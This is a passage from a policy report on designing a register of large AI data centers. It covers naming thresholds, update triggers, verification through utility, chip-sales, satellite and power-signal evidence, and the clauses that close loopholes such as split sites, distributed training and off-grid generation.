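The rule could set the threshold for naming tenants as a percentage of the site's capacity, such as the 25 percent that the customer-screening proposal uses for beneficial owners. This would work well in the invented hall, where 25 percent of the 200,000 H100-equivalents is 50,000. The register would name the tenants with 90,000 and 60,000 and leave out the fifty small ones.

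The same percentage fails on a larger campus. Epoch AI projected that the largest campus in 2026 would have 1.4 million H100-equivalents. A tenant there could use almost 350,000 of them without reaching 25 percent, although the same machines in its own building would be almost three and a half times the register's threshold of 100,000. Even a 10 percent rule would allow it nearly 140,000.

Setting the limit as a fixed amount of computing avoids this. Suppose the register's computing threshold is T, and each site's entry names every compute user with at least T/n there. A company would then need more than n registered sites to reach T without being named at any of them. If n is 10 and T is 100,000 H100-equivalents, the limit is 10,000 and the company would need at least eleven sites.

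That limit is 10 percent of capacity at the smallest registered site and about 0.7 percent at one with 1.4 million H100-equivalents. The number of names stays manageable because a site at the threshold can have at most ten compute users that large. The largest site could have 140 in theory but would probably have far fewer. For the hall with 52 tenants, the entry would list two by name and give the remaining 50,000 H100-equivalents as a single total.

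Setting n at ten is a judgment about how much unseen computing the government will tolerate. Running at half their peak 16-bit speed, 100,000 H100s would take about 23 days to perform 10^26 operations, Commerce's threshold for reporting a training run. Ten thousand would take nearly eight months. A tenant just below the limit could still do serious work in that time, so a government worried about smaller models should choose a larger n.

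Landlords can't always count their tenants' accelerators, but they know how much power each tenant has reserved. At 8-bit precision, 10,000 H100-equivalents correspond to roughly 1,130 of NVIDIA's Rubin accelerators, which need about 2.8 megawatts of site power. A landlord could report every tenant that has reserved more than about 2.8 megawatts, and the tenant would declare its machines. The agency would lower this figure as chips improved, along with the power threshold used to decide who receives a short form.

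The limit should apply to the capacity a contract reserves, whether or not the customer is using it. Otherwise a developer could fall below the limit between training runs and disappear from the entry. Cloud customers who share a pool of machines by the hour are harder to classify. The entry could list the cloud company as the pool's user, and list a customer separately once it reserves at least 10,000 H100-equivalents for, say, a week. Ten thousand H100s running at half speed would perform about 3 × 10^24 operations in a week, or about 3 percent of Commerce's reporting threshold.

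### Changes that require an update

The same arithmetic limits how late an update can be. A new compute user that took over a cluster of 100,000 H100s could complete a 10^26-operation training run in 23 days. On a cluster fourteen times as large, it would need less than two days. Under NERC's 13-month cycle, the regulator might learn about the new user long after it had trained a model and left. Even quarterly notices would often come too late unless they also covered plans, as in the Commerce proposal.

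The Texas list shows how quickly the parties can change. At a Vantage site called TX11, Microsoft's registration as occupant ended on November 4, 2025, and Oracle's began the next day under an entry that also covered a neighboring building. At the Black Pearl data center, Cipher was the occupant until January 22, 2026, and Amazon replaced it the next day. Both sites also moved to the list of large projects at the time, so the new entries may be due as much to the tax program as to the new tenants.

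Separate entries preserve the earlier occupant's name, which a single entry edited in place could lose. Oracle's registration numbers at several Abilene buildings end in "OC3", which suggests that the comptroller had issued earlier occupant numbers there, but the list doesn't include the names attached to those earlier numbers. An AI register should record the date the old role ended and add the new role below it.

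A registration also needs updating when the site's purpose changes. When the Public Utility Commission of Texas adopted its register of cryptocurrency mines, it declined to create a process for leaving it. An operator that repurposes a mine may simply let the registration lapse. That is reasonable for a register concerned only with mines, but an AI regulator would want to know if an operator had just filled a former mine with accelerators, and should not have to infer this from a missing renewal.

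A workable set of triggers could look like this:

| Event | Who reports it | When |
|---|---|---|
| A new owner, operator or holder of the accelerators takes over | The outgoing and incoming companies | Before the change takes effect |
| A compute user reaches the naming limit, or a named one leaves | The company that sells or leases it the computing | Before the first machines become available to it, or within 15 days after it leaves |
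| A lender or court takes control of the site or the accelerators | Whoever takes control | Within five working days |
| Installed computing rises or falls by 10,000 H100-equivalents | The operator | Within 15 days |
| The site closes or changes its main purpose | The operator, or the owner if the operator has gone | Within 15 days |
| Nothing has changed | The operator, after checking with the other parties | Once a year |

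The 15-day limit comes from the customer-screening proposal. Lenders get a short period after the event because nobody can give reliable advance notice of a default. As in NERC's draft, reporting a change should not postpone the annual confirmation.

Entries should also include the date each lease or computing contract ends. At Meta's Louisiana campus, the operator and compute user could both change after the initial four-year term. If the entry gave the term's end date, the regulator could ask about renewal some months ahead.

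## Checking the entries and finding facilities that did not register

A register can be wrong because a company filed a false entry or because a site is missing. The regulator tests an entry by starting from a known address and comparing each declared figure with evidence from another source. It has to search the whole country to find a missing site, and smaller sites are harder to find.

### Power records

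A utility's records can confirm where a site is, who holds the account, how much power the contract allows, when the connection went live and how much electricity the site has used since. The best billing meters measure that use to within 0.1 percent, and other common classes to within 0.2 or 0.5 percent (Parshall 2026, *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*). At a site drawing 100 megawatts, an error of 0.5 percent is half a megawatt.

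The regulator cannot convert megawatts into computing power precisely without knowing which chips a facility contains. By the conversions used earlier, 100 megawatts could mean 56,000 H100-equivalents or about 354,000, and even a perfect meter reading would not narrow that range.

Power records are better at exposing an entry that is too low. An operator who declares 10,000 Rubins has accounted for about 25 megawatts. If the site regularly draws 80 megawatts, the operator has to explain the other 55. A low reading is much weaker evidence, since the machines may be idle, the hall may be half empty, or the site may generate some of its own power. The regulator can partly check on-site generation using other records. Parshall notes that power plants report their generation monthly and that grid operators meter whatever a site exports. A campus with its own gas turbines also normally needs an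 air-quality permit.

### Chip sales and shipping records

Sellers' ledgers show the type and number of accelerators each company bought, which the power records do not. The ledgers are useful because so few companies make the key components. *How to Catch a GPU* points out that one company, TSMC, fabricates almost all advanced logic chips and that only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI accelerators need.

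Epoch AI used public evidence to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips, or 78 percent, to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. *How to Catch a GPU* predicts that further work could trace many of these, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. That is still enough to fill several sites above a threshold of 100,000 H100-equivalents. A regulator with the power to demand the ledgers should be able to trace more chips than outsiders have.

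Sales records don't show where the chips ended up, so this check works best on a company's total. Suppose a company has bought 300,000 accelerators, and the register shows 220,000 installed under its name and 30,000 in storage. The missing 50,000 may be in transit, in another country, resold, or in an undeclared building. Epoch AI assumes about three months between sale and deployment, so a gap that lasts half a year is reason to write to the company. Shipping papers can then show where the chips were delivered. Some proposals would go further and track every chip from the factory instead of registering sites.

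### Estimating a site's power from above

Epoch AI's estimates of large sites are the best public demonstration of how much an outsider can learn about them without entering them. Its researchers locate a site from news reports, permits or earlier images, then look for cooling equipment, a row of backup generators and a substation, which together distinguish a modern AI data center from a warehouse or factory. In images with a resolution of 30 centimeters or better, they can count the fans on each cooling unit.

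From the type of unit, the number and diameter of its fans and the floor space it takes up, a statistical model estimates how much heat it can remove. Epoch AI fitted the model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. Two formulas then give the site's power:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

total power = IT power × peak overhead

The first formula includes a cooling overhead because the cooling equipment also removes heat from power supplies and lighting. The peak overhead in the second formula is the factor for cooling and electrical losses used earlier. Unless it has better evidence, Epoch AI lowers this factor from 1.4 to 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon.

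At Google's data center in Omaha, the images show seven cooling towers on one building, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. Epoch AI's model estimated their combined cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts, close to the figure of about 212 megawatts calculated from the water flow listed in a permit. Most checks show a looser match. When Epoch AI compared the model's results with other figures, such as estimates based on the number of chips, the results ranged from 77 to 118 percent of those figures, even though it had used the same reference data to tune the model. Epoch AI expects 80 percent of its IT power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

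That margin is wide, but a regulator can still use it to check entries. If the regulator estimates 100 megawatts from the images, the true figure probably lies between 71 and 140. An entry of 85 megawatts would pass, and one of 40 would justify a visit.

The worst mistakes come from misreading the equipment. Epoch AI once applied its cooling-tower model to air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin and got 1.5 gigawatts, which is far too high for a building of that size. The model does not cover Amazon's standard building, which has no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of chips. A regulator could not simply copy the method and would have to train its own analysts. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* observes that Epoch AI has published its calculations but no detailed guide to reading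 the images.

Documents narrow the estimate of a site's power use. An air-quality permit lists the number and size of the backup generators, which companies often match to the site's peak load, although the largest AI sites increasingly install far less backup capacity. For the Abilene campus, Epoch AI compared six estimates of the power per building, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts, and settled on 147. A regulator could make the same kind of comparison and check whether the declared figure falls within the range.

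Computing power is harder to estimate than electrical power because Epoch AI usually has to infer the type of chip from what the owner was buying at the time. The type of chip greatly affects how much computing a site gets from its power. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's New Carlisle campus has 1,037 megawatts of IT power and 818,000 H100-equivalents, while SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis has 946 megawatts and 1,112,000 H100-equivalents, or 36 percent more computing on 9 percent less power. Images also do not show who uses the computing power, and Epoch AI says it sometimes does not know who uses a site, or how much of it they use, even when the rest of its analysis is sound.

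### Counting the machines

An inspector inside the building can determine the type and number of accelerators and see which halls share a fast network. A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents could consist of 11,300 Rubins, which fit in 157 racks of 72. One person can count that many racks in a morning and open a sample of them.

The sample does not need to be large. If 16 of the 157 racks held something other than what the operator declared, a random selection of 30 would include at least one of them about 97 percent of the time. The inspector must choose the racks, though. The inspector should also compare serial numbers with the sellers' records, which also catches machines that have moved from one registered site to another.

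Counting the machines doesn't reveal whose models run on them. For that, the regulator depends on the companies' separate statements and can ask for contracts or invoices if the statements conflict. Treaty proposals add tamper-proof cameras, sensors on power and network cables, and repeat runs of declared workloads. A domestic register would rarely need such measures, since its entries name the user but don't cover what the user does.

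| Check | Fields it can confirm | Error | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility and connection records | Location, account holder, power, start date | 0.1 to 0.5 percent for the meter | Type and number of accelerators |
| Chip sales and shipping records | Type and number bought, buyer | 22 percent of chips worldwide not traced to an owner from public evidence | Where the chips are now |
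| Satellite images and permits | Location, construction stage, power | Within a factor of 1.4 in 80 percent of IT power estimates | Equipment inside, compute user |
| Inspection with a count | Type and number installed, network links | Close to zero for a full count | Whose models are running |

### How small a site can an image reveal?

Epoch AI has also searched for unknown sites. It estimates that its database covered 46 percent of the world's deployed AI computing on December 3, 2026, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. The database concentrates on large, recent sites, mostly in the United States, so the figure doesn't measure how much a determined government would miss within its own borders. The researchers found some sites by luck. While looking for a Meta site in Ohio, they came across Amazon and Microsoft data centers in the same business park.

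*How to Catch a GPU* examines how the evidence of a data center changes as the site gets smaller. The machines in a facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents fit in about 2,000 square meters, but the facility gives off about 10 megawatts of heat and needs an array of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings smaller than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, so a small building surrounded by cooling towers looks odd.

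At 1,000 H100-equivalents, a site draws roughly 1 megawatt and no longer stands out. It uses the same kind of air-cooled chiller as hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. Its electricity bill does little to identify it, because hospitals and cold stores draw a megawatt just as steadily. At 100 H100-equivalents, the facility fits in a 12-meter shipping container with ordinary air conditioning.

A small experiment supports the dividing line. Joshua Clymer built a program that classifies satellite images, and *How to Catch a GPU* reports that the program recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in the sample but missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. Four sites are weak evidence, and the paper acknowledges that its 10,000-chip limit is based on a single open analysis.

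Detecting a site depends on the heat it gives off, and chips keep doing more computing for the same heat. For now, a register with a threshold of 100,000 H100-equivalents covers only sites that should be visible. At the rate of improvement assumed earlier, that will remain true for roughly two years, about as long as the 10-megawatt limit for short forms will last.

### Searching the electricity grid

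Parshall asks whether grid data could reveal much smaller sites, even those with only the 16 H100s that the draft treaty would leave unmonitored. Such a site would draw about 16 kilowatts for its servers and 10 for cooling, roughly as much as 20 American households.

The method uses two numbers that most utilities can already calculate, a customer's average load and its load factor, which is the average load divided by the peak. A typical business closes at night and has a load factor of about 0.5, whereas accelerators run day and night and push the load factor toward one. In federal survey data, about 943,000 of the country's 5.9 million commercial buildings average more than 25 kilowatts. Parshall then counted buildings that averaged more than 50 kilowatts and had a typical monthly load factor above 0.9. There were six in a set of 796 metered buildings and about eight in a national simulation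 of 492,000 buildings.

If the measured share held across the 492,000 buildings, about 3,700 would be flagged, compared with eight at the simulated share. The metered buildings were a convenience sample, so neither figure is a dependable false-alarm rate. An agency could probably visit 3,700 buildings over a year or two, but it should budget for that many visits rather than eight.

Parshall also tested whether a small site shows up further upstream, on the feeders that carry power from a local substation to its customers. When 16 H100s and their cooling switch on, the load jumps by 26 kilowatts. On a meter carrying about a megawatt, ordinary equipment causes daytime jumps of 30 to 53 kilowatts, which hide it. At night the 26-kilowatt jump is seven or eight times the background noise. If the utility also has meters downstream, it can subtract their readings from the upstream total, and the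 jump in the remainder is five to seven times the noise even by day. These measurements come mainly from meters on the Caltech campus. Parshall found no public data from the protection equipment that utilities use on real feeders. Parshall also discloses that AI wrote the appendices containing the details.

Utilities have done something similar. In the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year. Parshall estimates that they had about 4,000 sites of 20 to 40 kilowatts each. The utility BC Hydro used about 9,000 devices to compare the electricity its feeders delivered with what customers' meters recorded, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80 percent. Sacramento's utility flagged homes averaging only 3.8 kilowatts and gave lists of them to the police, which led to a lawsuit.

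The search fails when the accelerators sit behind the meter of a much larger customer, such as a factory. No reading then separates the two loads, so the agency has to visit. If N sites could be hosts, k of them really are, and inspectors choose at random, the number of visits needed to find at least one with 95 percent probability is approximately:

visits = N × (1 − 0.05^(1/k))

Parshall estimates that 235,000 American sites use so much power that adding 16 H100s would not obviously change their consumption. A covert training run of 10^26 operations would need about 131 such sites, and to find one of them, inspectors would have to make about 2,650 visits a year for two years. A run a tenth as large would need 13 sites, and the number of visits would rise to about 24,100 a year, compared with the around 30,000 made by OSHA, the federal workplace-safety agency. These figures assume that an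 inspector who enters the right building always finds the machines.

Checking is far easier for a national register. About fifty American industrial sites are large enough to absorb the load of 20,000 H100s, or 32 megawatts, and an agency could visit every one. A 10-megawatt site on the public grid would also be hard to hide from its utility. The median feeder in Parshall's source peaks at about 6.5 megawatts, so the utility would have had to build something to serve the site. Parshall leaves out power generated off the grid, so this result does not apply to a campus that runs entirely on its own turbines.

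### Recognizing training from the power meter

Once a utility has reported a large unexplained load, the regulator wants to know what it is. Regular swings in the site's power use, which already concern grid planners, may provide part of the answer. Chips training a model in sync pause about once a second to exchange results, so the site's power use falls and rises at that rate.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a detector for the regular fluctuation in power draw that training steps produce. The frequency drifts because each step finishes only when the slowest chip does, so overheating or a congested network can slow the whole run for hours. A test for one fixed frequency soon stops detecting the fluctuation.

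Their program cuts five minutes of meter readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds. In each frame it measures how strongly the power oscillates at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second, relative to the median for that frame. It then searches for the path through the frames that follows the strongest oscillation, subtracting a penalty whenever the path jumps to another frequency:

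score = (total strength along the path − penalties for jumps) ÷ number of frames

A drifting beat leaves a continuous path from frame to frame, which produces a high score. Random fluctuations score low because they do not line up across frames. The researchers set the alarm threshold so that 1 percent of simulated sites without a dominant training run would trigger it.

In tests on 200 simulated recordings of each kind, the detector caught every training run when the beat drifted moderately and 96 percent when it drifted most. The better of two fixed-frequency tests caught 98 percent of runs with no drift but only 23 percent with moderate drift.

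The meter must take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, detection fell to 33 percent because the beat is too fast to register at that rate. Ordinary smart meters record a value every 15 minutes or every hour, so a regulator would have to install its own. It would also have to combine many recordings before acting, because a day contains 288 five-minute periods, and at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent an innocent site would trigger about three alarms a day. The researchers' method for combining a full day of recordings raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days.

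None of the recordings came from a real data center. The model of training is based on published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues wrote the model of ordinary use themselves and have not compared it with measured power. Real sites may also contain other loads that rise and fall regularly, such as large batches of queries processed in step, or the chips' own power controls. A detection therefore shows a periodic schedule, but someone still has to find the cause. An operator can sometimes disguise the pattern, but doing so usually uses up a considerable amount of computing.

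Given those limits, the method suits one task in a register, testing an entry that declares a site is used only to run finished models. It would not reveal the size of a training run or whose it was.

### Two registers that missed sites

Experience with registers suggests that operators simply failing to file is a bigger problem than clever concealment. In the first round of EU data-center reporting, around 770 facilities filed. That was about 36 percent of the estimated 2,000-plus eligible sites, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Renewables represent 87% of energy consumption in EU data centres*. No country supplied full information on how many data centers it had, according to the Irish Examiner's *Report criticises Ireland's 'struggle to implement necessary systems'*.

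Companies were only partly to blame for the missing reports. *Remaining EED reporting deficiencies need immediate attention* (Dietrich, 2025) found that at the end of January 2025, more than four months after the first reports were due, 21 countries had not enacted the national rules for reporting. Three had not named anyone to run the process, so operators there could not file.

In the next round, the number of reporting sites in the Netherlands rose from 80 to 104. Outside estimates of the Dutch total ran from 184 to 289, though these may include sites too small to report. The entries were also incomplete. Uptime Institute's *Incomplete data threatens effectiveness of EED* (2025) calculated that 27 percent of the reporting facilities, with 48 percent of the floor space, omitted their total and IT energy use, so larger sites were evidently more likely to leave these fields blank. Uptime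 Institute's *Coverage and quality concerns persist in EU's EED data* (2026) attributed some of the second round's problems to worries about confidentiality.

The 36 percent is uncertain because there is no official count of European data centers. *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025), which consultants wrote for the European Commission, draws on commercial directories for its baseline figures, including one whose listings come mostly from the operators themselves. *Revealed* (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026) describes a later list that journalists compiled from planning documents, national databases, operators' statements and satellite images. It has about 2,900 sites in 32 countries, about 800 of them only planned. That leaves roughly 2,100 in operation, close to the consultants' estimate, although the two lists cover different countries and may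 use different size limits.

In the second case, a fire at a fertilizer depot in the town of West, Texas, set off its store of ammonium nitrate on April 17, 2013. The explosion killed 15 people and injured more than 260. A federal security program required companies holding dangerous chemicals above set amounts to file a questionnaire with the Department of Homeland Security. The depot's owner had never filed one, and the department did not know the site existed.

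The company had told a Texas state agency that it stored up to 270 tons of ammonium nitrate, far more than the federal threshold. Anyone who compared the state's list with the federal one before the fire would have seen that the company had not filed with the federal program. Filing might not have prevented the disaster, since the program dealt more with theft and terrorism than with fire safety. But the department relied on companies to come forward, so it missed a small business that didn't know about the rule or ignored it. Four months after the fire, President Obama ordered the agencies responsible for chemical safety to improve how they share data.

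### A checking routine in order of cost

An AI register should start with checks that need only a computer and send people out last.

1. When an entry arrives, the regulator tests its arithmetic. The declared accelerators should need about as much power as the site has, and the owner, operator and compute user should tell the same story about their contracts.
2. Every quarter, it matches the register against other lists: utility customers above 10 megawatts, NERC's registry if FERC approves it, tax exemptions, air-quality permits and public databases such as Epoch AI's. Each unmatched site gets a letter. Staff have to align the units first, because Epoch AI counts buildings up to about 10 kilometers apart as one data center if they share an owner or operator.
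3. It adds up each company's declared accelerators and compares the total with the sellers' records.
4. It buys satellite images of sites that failed an earlier check, of campuses under construction, and of areas where a utility has reported a large new load.
5. It inspects the sites that remain unexplained, along with some chosen at random. A fast power meter is an option where the dispute concerns training.

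The random visits matter because the other checks catch only the errors they were designed to catch. The program can be modest. If inspectors visit 30 randomly chosen sites from a register of 340 and find every entry accurate, the regulator can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than one entry in ten is false.

### Signs that a register is failing

The EU's 770 facilities show that the number of entries is a poor measure of success. A regulator can estimate how many sites are missing by comparing the register with a list that somebody else compiled. Suppose the register has 300 sites and an outside list has 100, of which 80 are also on the register. If the register has captured the same 80 percent of all sites, the true total is 300 ÷ 0.8, or 375, and 75 are missing. The outside list identifies only 20 of those. The real gap is probably wider, because sites obscure enough to be missing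 from one list tend to be missing from the other too.

Other warning signs appear in the entries. AI campuses add halls and replace chips all the time, so a register full of annual confirmations that nothing has changed is almost certainly out of date. Blank fields at the largest sites, as in the Dutch data, are worse than blanks spread evenly. A cluster of sites declared just under the threshold suggests that companies are building or counting to stay below it, as does a growing gap between the number of accelerators sold in the country and the number on the register.

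The routine is working if the regulator's own list-matching finds the unregistered sites. But if journalists keep finding them first, the regulator should assume that there are more and move staff from checking entries to searching for sites.

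## How facilities stay off the register, and the clauses that answer it

Europe's missing data centers seem to be off the register mostly because nobody filed for them. But a company can also stay off a register legally, by arranging its sites, contracts or power supply so that the rule never applies. More inspectors won't help with that, because a regulator can't penalize a company for not filing a form it wasn't required to file. The law has to be worded to cover these arrangements.

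How much the clauses should cover depends on whom the law is meant to bind. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* distinguishes between commercial companies, well-funded private groups and governments. A company that works around a rule usually does so to save money or protect a secret, and it will file once avoidance costs more than filing. It also has lenders, auditors and employees who would have to go along with a lie. A government determined to hide a project will spend almost any amount to do so, and it can tell its own utilities what to report.

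### Dividing capacity among companies or sites

The cheapest way for an owner to divide a campus is to assign each hall to a different subsidiary, so that every subsidiary stays below the threshold. This costs little beyond legal fees and doesn't affect performance, since no machines move. It works if the register applies its threshold to each registrant, but not if it counts everything at the site.

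Physically separate sites are harder to count as one facility. Lorica (2026), in *There's a catch with smaller AI data centers*, reports that a newly approved grid rule in parts of the eastern United States adds together related facilities within one mile of each other once their total demand reaches 50 megawatts. Such a rule is easy to apply with a map, but it counts related sites two miles apart separately. That is a problem for a register of AI data centers because distance matters much less for AI training than for a local power line.

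The two-part threshold suggested earlier has the same weakness. A site just under 10 megawatts, too small to receive the short form, can hold about 4,000 Rubins, or 35,000 H100-equivalents. Three such sites together exceed the threshold of 100,000 H100-equivalents, yet none would have to file.

The answer is a common-control clause, which adds up the computing at every site that a company and its affiliates control, however far apart, and requires an entry for each site once the total reaches the threshold. If control meant majority ownership, Meta's Louisiana campus would be counted with other data centers held by Blue Owl's funds, and not with those of Meta, the minority owner that runs it. The clause should therefore also add up the computing at all sites where the same company is the compute user.

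Without a lower limit, this clause would make a large cloud company list every server room that contains a few accelerators. A drafter can exempt sites below some floor, and the choice of floor determines how finely a company must divide its machines to escape:

sites needed = register threshold ÷ floor

If sites with 1,000 or more H100-equivalents had to register, a company would need just over 100 smaller sites to hold 100,000 H100-equivalents without registering. Few companies would take on a hundred leases and power accounts to avoid filing a registration form.

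Adding up machines by owner also has a side effect for investment funds. A fund with majority stakes in three rival operators would have to combine their machines in one total, even though those machines never work together. The register entries can note that the sites are run separately. Each site also needs a single identification number so that the regulator doesn't count a joint venture twice.

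### Training spread over many sites

Splitting a training run across sites used to slow it down greatly, because the chips exchange results after every step. With newer methods, each site trains its own copy of the model on different data for many steps before the sites average their changes. This often cuts communication by as much as a factor of 500, according to Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*. They call a run "distributed" when one organization coordinates it across distant sites, and "decentralized" when many parties contribute machines and nobody is in charge. A law can place a duty on the coordinator of a distributed run, but a decentralized run has no coordinator, so the law can only reach the contributors one by one.

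Large developers already distribute training across data centers for ordinary commercial reasons. Kryś and colleagues give GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 as examples. Power and cooling limits are now pushing clusters of more than 100,000 accelerators beyond single data centers (Shilov 2026, *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*). NVIDIA trained a model with 340 billion parameters across two data centers about 1,000 kilometers apart, at over 96 percent of the speed it got from one.

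Splitting a training run across sites can add little cost for a company that builds its own network. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* analyzes a hypothetical 10-gigawatt run across 23 sites joined by 4,800 kilometers of fiber. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centers, and would add at most five days to a 100-day run. Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer single campuses where they can get enough power, because every link can fail and every site needs its own permits. A register would handle this kind of split well, because even the smallest site would draw 300 megawatts.

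Sites joined by slower links are harder to catch with a network test. Lorica reports that Core Automation trained a model of roughly 32 billion parameters across American and Asian sites over a 25-gigabit-per-second connection, a twelfth of the speed at which the Commerce Department's proposal would have treated machines as connected. The company reported slightly better results than its baseline, although a separate experiment across three supercomputers produced a worse model than centralized training. A network test alone will therefore miss some sites that train together, so the common-control clause has to apply even where the link is slow.

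Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, takes the division much further. Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which drafted the treaty described earlier, and tests whether a rich developer could defeat that treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents per unmonitored site. The sites communicate over ordinary broadband at 100 megabits per second while the authorities actively search for them. The developer has about two years, a limit that comes from a formula for the longest sensible training run:

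longest run = 1 ÷ (growth in hardware + growth in software + growth in spending)

Beyond a certain length, a training run would do worse than one that started later with better chips, better methods and more money. This limit is calculated from growth rates, each expressed as the natural logarithm of a yearly factor. At recent growth rates, it is about four and a half months. Rahman assumes that a treaty would slow hardware progress to 6 percent a year, software to 50 percent and spending to 3 percent, which would raise the limit to 740 days.

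A simulator then subtracts the losses from spreading training across sites. The copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, and averaging many copies wastes some of what each has learned. With 34 sites, only 37 percent of the computing remains useful. Small sites cause a further loss because they have little memory and can hold only a small model, which the developer then trains on far more data than is efficient. The table's last column accounts for this by giving the size of an efficient centralized run that would produce an equally good model.

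| Training threshold, in operations | Where it comes from | Sites | Hardware cost | Equivalent centralized run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | Ban in the draft treaty | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 10^26 | California's SB 53 | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 |

At 10^25 operations, the distributed run costs about three times as much as a centralized one. At the top of the range, the developer spends $3.8 billion on a model that a centralized run a fifth as large could have matched. Rahman concludes that distributed training can exceed every existing or proposed training threshold on hardware below every proposed monitoring threshold, though the extra cost makes it unattractive for now.

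These results are a much bigger problem for the treaty than for a domestic register. Thirty-four sites of 16 H100-equivalents contain 544 in total, which would fit in one small building that no domestic register would list. Even the 4,706 sites hold only about 75,000. If those were all on one campus, they would have to be reported on a short form but would fall below the threshold for a full entry.

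A site register lists facilities with large amounts of computing power, so it does not capture every large training run. A site with just under 100,000 H100s, running at half its peak 16-bit speed, could perform nearly 6 × 10^26 operations in four and a half months. A government that wants to know about every run above 10^26 operations must separately require developers to report them, as in the Commerce proposal.

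The simulator's figures also extrapolate far beyond what has been tested. Covenant-72B, the largest published run using the simulator's main method, used 4.8 × 10^23 operations. The experiments behind the most important efficiency estimates had at most 16 copies of the model, while the larger scenarios have up to 250 times as many. The setups in the table only just reach their thresholds in two years, so a developer limited to six months would need at least four times as many chips, though Rahman argues that such a limit would not change the conclusion.

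Actual distributed training is moving toward what the simulation describes but is still far behind it. At the end of 2025, the largest models trained over the internet had used about a thousandth as much computing as the leading models, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). Such runs were growing 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for the leading models, but Epoch AI doubted that they would catch up this decade because their organizers would struggle to gather enough chips. Macrocosmos' *Orion-100B* has since announced distributed training at the scale of 100 billion parameters. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* also expected governments to be able to keep track of leading developers, but warned that a shift to reinforcement learning could make this harder. In reinforcement learning, a model learns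 from its own scored attempts, which separate sites can generate with little communication.

### Must small sites be watched too?

Scher and Thiergart think smaller data centers may also have to be registered under a treaty, since a government that breaks the treaty can split a training run among many of them. They would rather track chips than search for buildings, because hidden data centers are hard to detect and few companies make the chips.

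In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) also plan for states determined to hide violations, and treat scattered collections of chips as a separate problem from the misuse of declared data centers. They propose six overlapping kinds of verification, from security features inside the chips to interviews and intelligence work, and the methods that rely on people are the closest to ready.

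A domestic register doesn't need a threshold as low as 16 H100-equivalents, which would bring in many university laboratories and small businesses in order to catch a company that has little reason to scatter its machines. Low-communication training lets a developer spread its chips across sites, but Kryś and colleagues stress that it does not reduce the number of chips needed. Comparing each company's purchases with the machines it declares therefore still works when the machines are spread out.

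Two of the countermeasures that Rahman examines would fit into a register law, and one is a reward for whistleblowers. A company with hundreds of sites needs many people to install and maintain the equipment, and any of them could report the company. The American program for securities fraud pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalty, and the Senate has passed a bill to create a similar program for chip-export violations. Rahman thinks such programs would work well against private evaders but poorly against states, whose employees are hard to reach or protect. The programs would also attract some mistaken or malicious reports.

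The other clause would count memory as well as speed. Some older chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so a site can stay under a limit on computing and still hold a large model. Rahman would add a limit to the treaty equal to the memory of 16 H100s. A violator would then need about five times as many sites for a model of the same quality, and reaching 10^25 operations would cost roughly 50 percent more. At a threshold of 100,000 H100-equivalents, recording memory as well would probably make little difference.

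### Generating power on site

NERC's August draft leaves out any campus that runs entirely on its own generators. A campus with both turbines and a grid connection is harder to classify. The threshold is based on total connected load, but the text Brinckman presented requires that load to be "supplied through" equipment connected to the grid, so the owner could argue that the part running on turbines doesn't count.

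Few companies would buy turbines just to avoid registering a data center. Lorica notes that Anthropic is reportedly spending $3.4 billion on 1.7 gigawatts of gas-fired generators, or $2 million per megawatt. Building a data center costs about $12 million per megawatt of IT capacity by Epoch AI's figures, so the generators add substantially to the cost even before fuel. They can also lead to disputes with neighbors, and xAI faces one lawsuit over allegedly unpermitted turbines and another over noise. Companies accept these drawbacks because connecting to the grid is slow. Requests above 200 megawatts were taking more than 55 months.

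Because developers choose on-site power for speed, it will keep growing whatever a register requires, and a test based on the grid connection will miss more sites each year. The clause should instead use total load, meaning the most power that the site's installed equipment can draw at once from any source. It should exclude generator capacity, because a site with a full set of backup generators would otherwise appear twice its real size.

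An off-grid campus has no utility to supply its address or confirm its power figure, so the regulator loses its best source of information and has to rely on the company to come forward. A clause could require gas suppliers to report any new customer, and air-quality agencies any new permit, that involves generating more than 10 megawatts at a computing site. This would add work for offices that have no other connection with AI.

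### Hiding the real party

A campus held through a shell company still appears on the register, because somebody has to file for the building. But if the shell's owner also controls three other campuses, the regulator can't see the connection and so can't apply the common-control clause. Any register that records only the names of legal entities has this weakness, including the Texas tax list.

The shell costs very little to set up, but using it to get a large power contract is harder. Epoch AI observes that utilities worry about new customers defaulting on these contracts. A company with no assets therefore probably needs a guarantee from its parent, in which case a utility or lender already has the parent's name on file.

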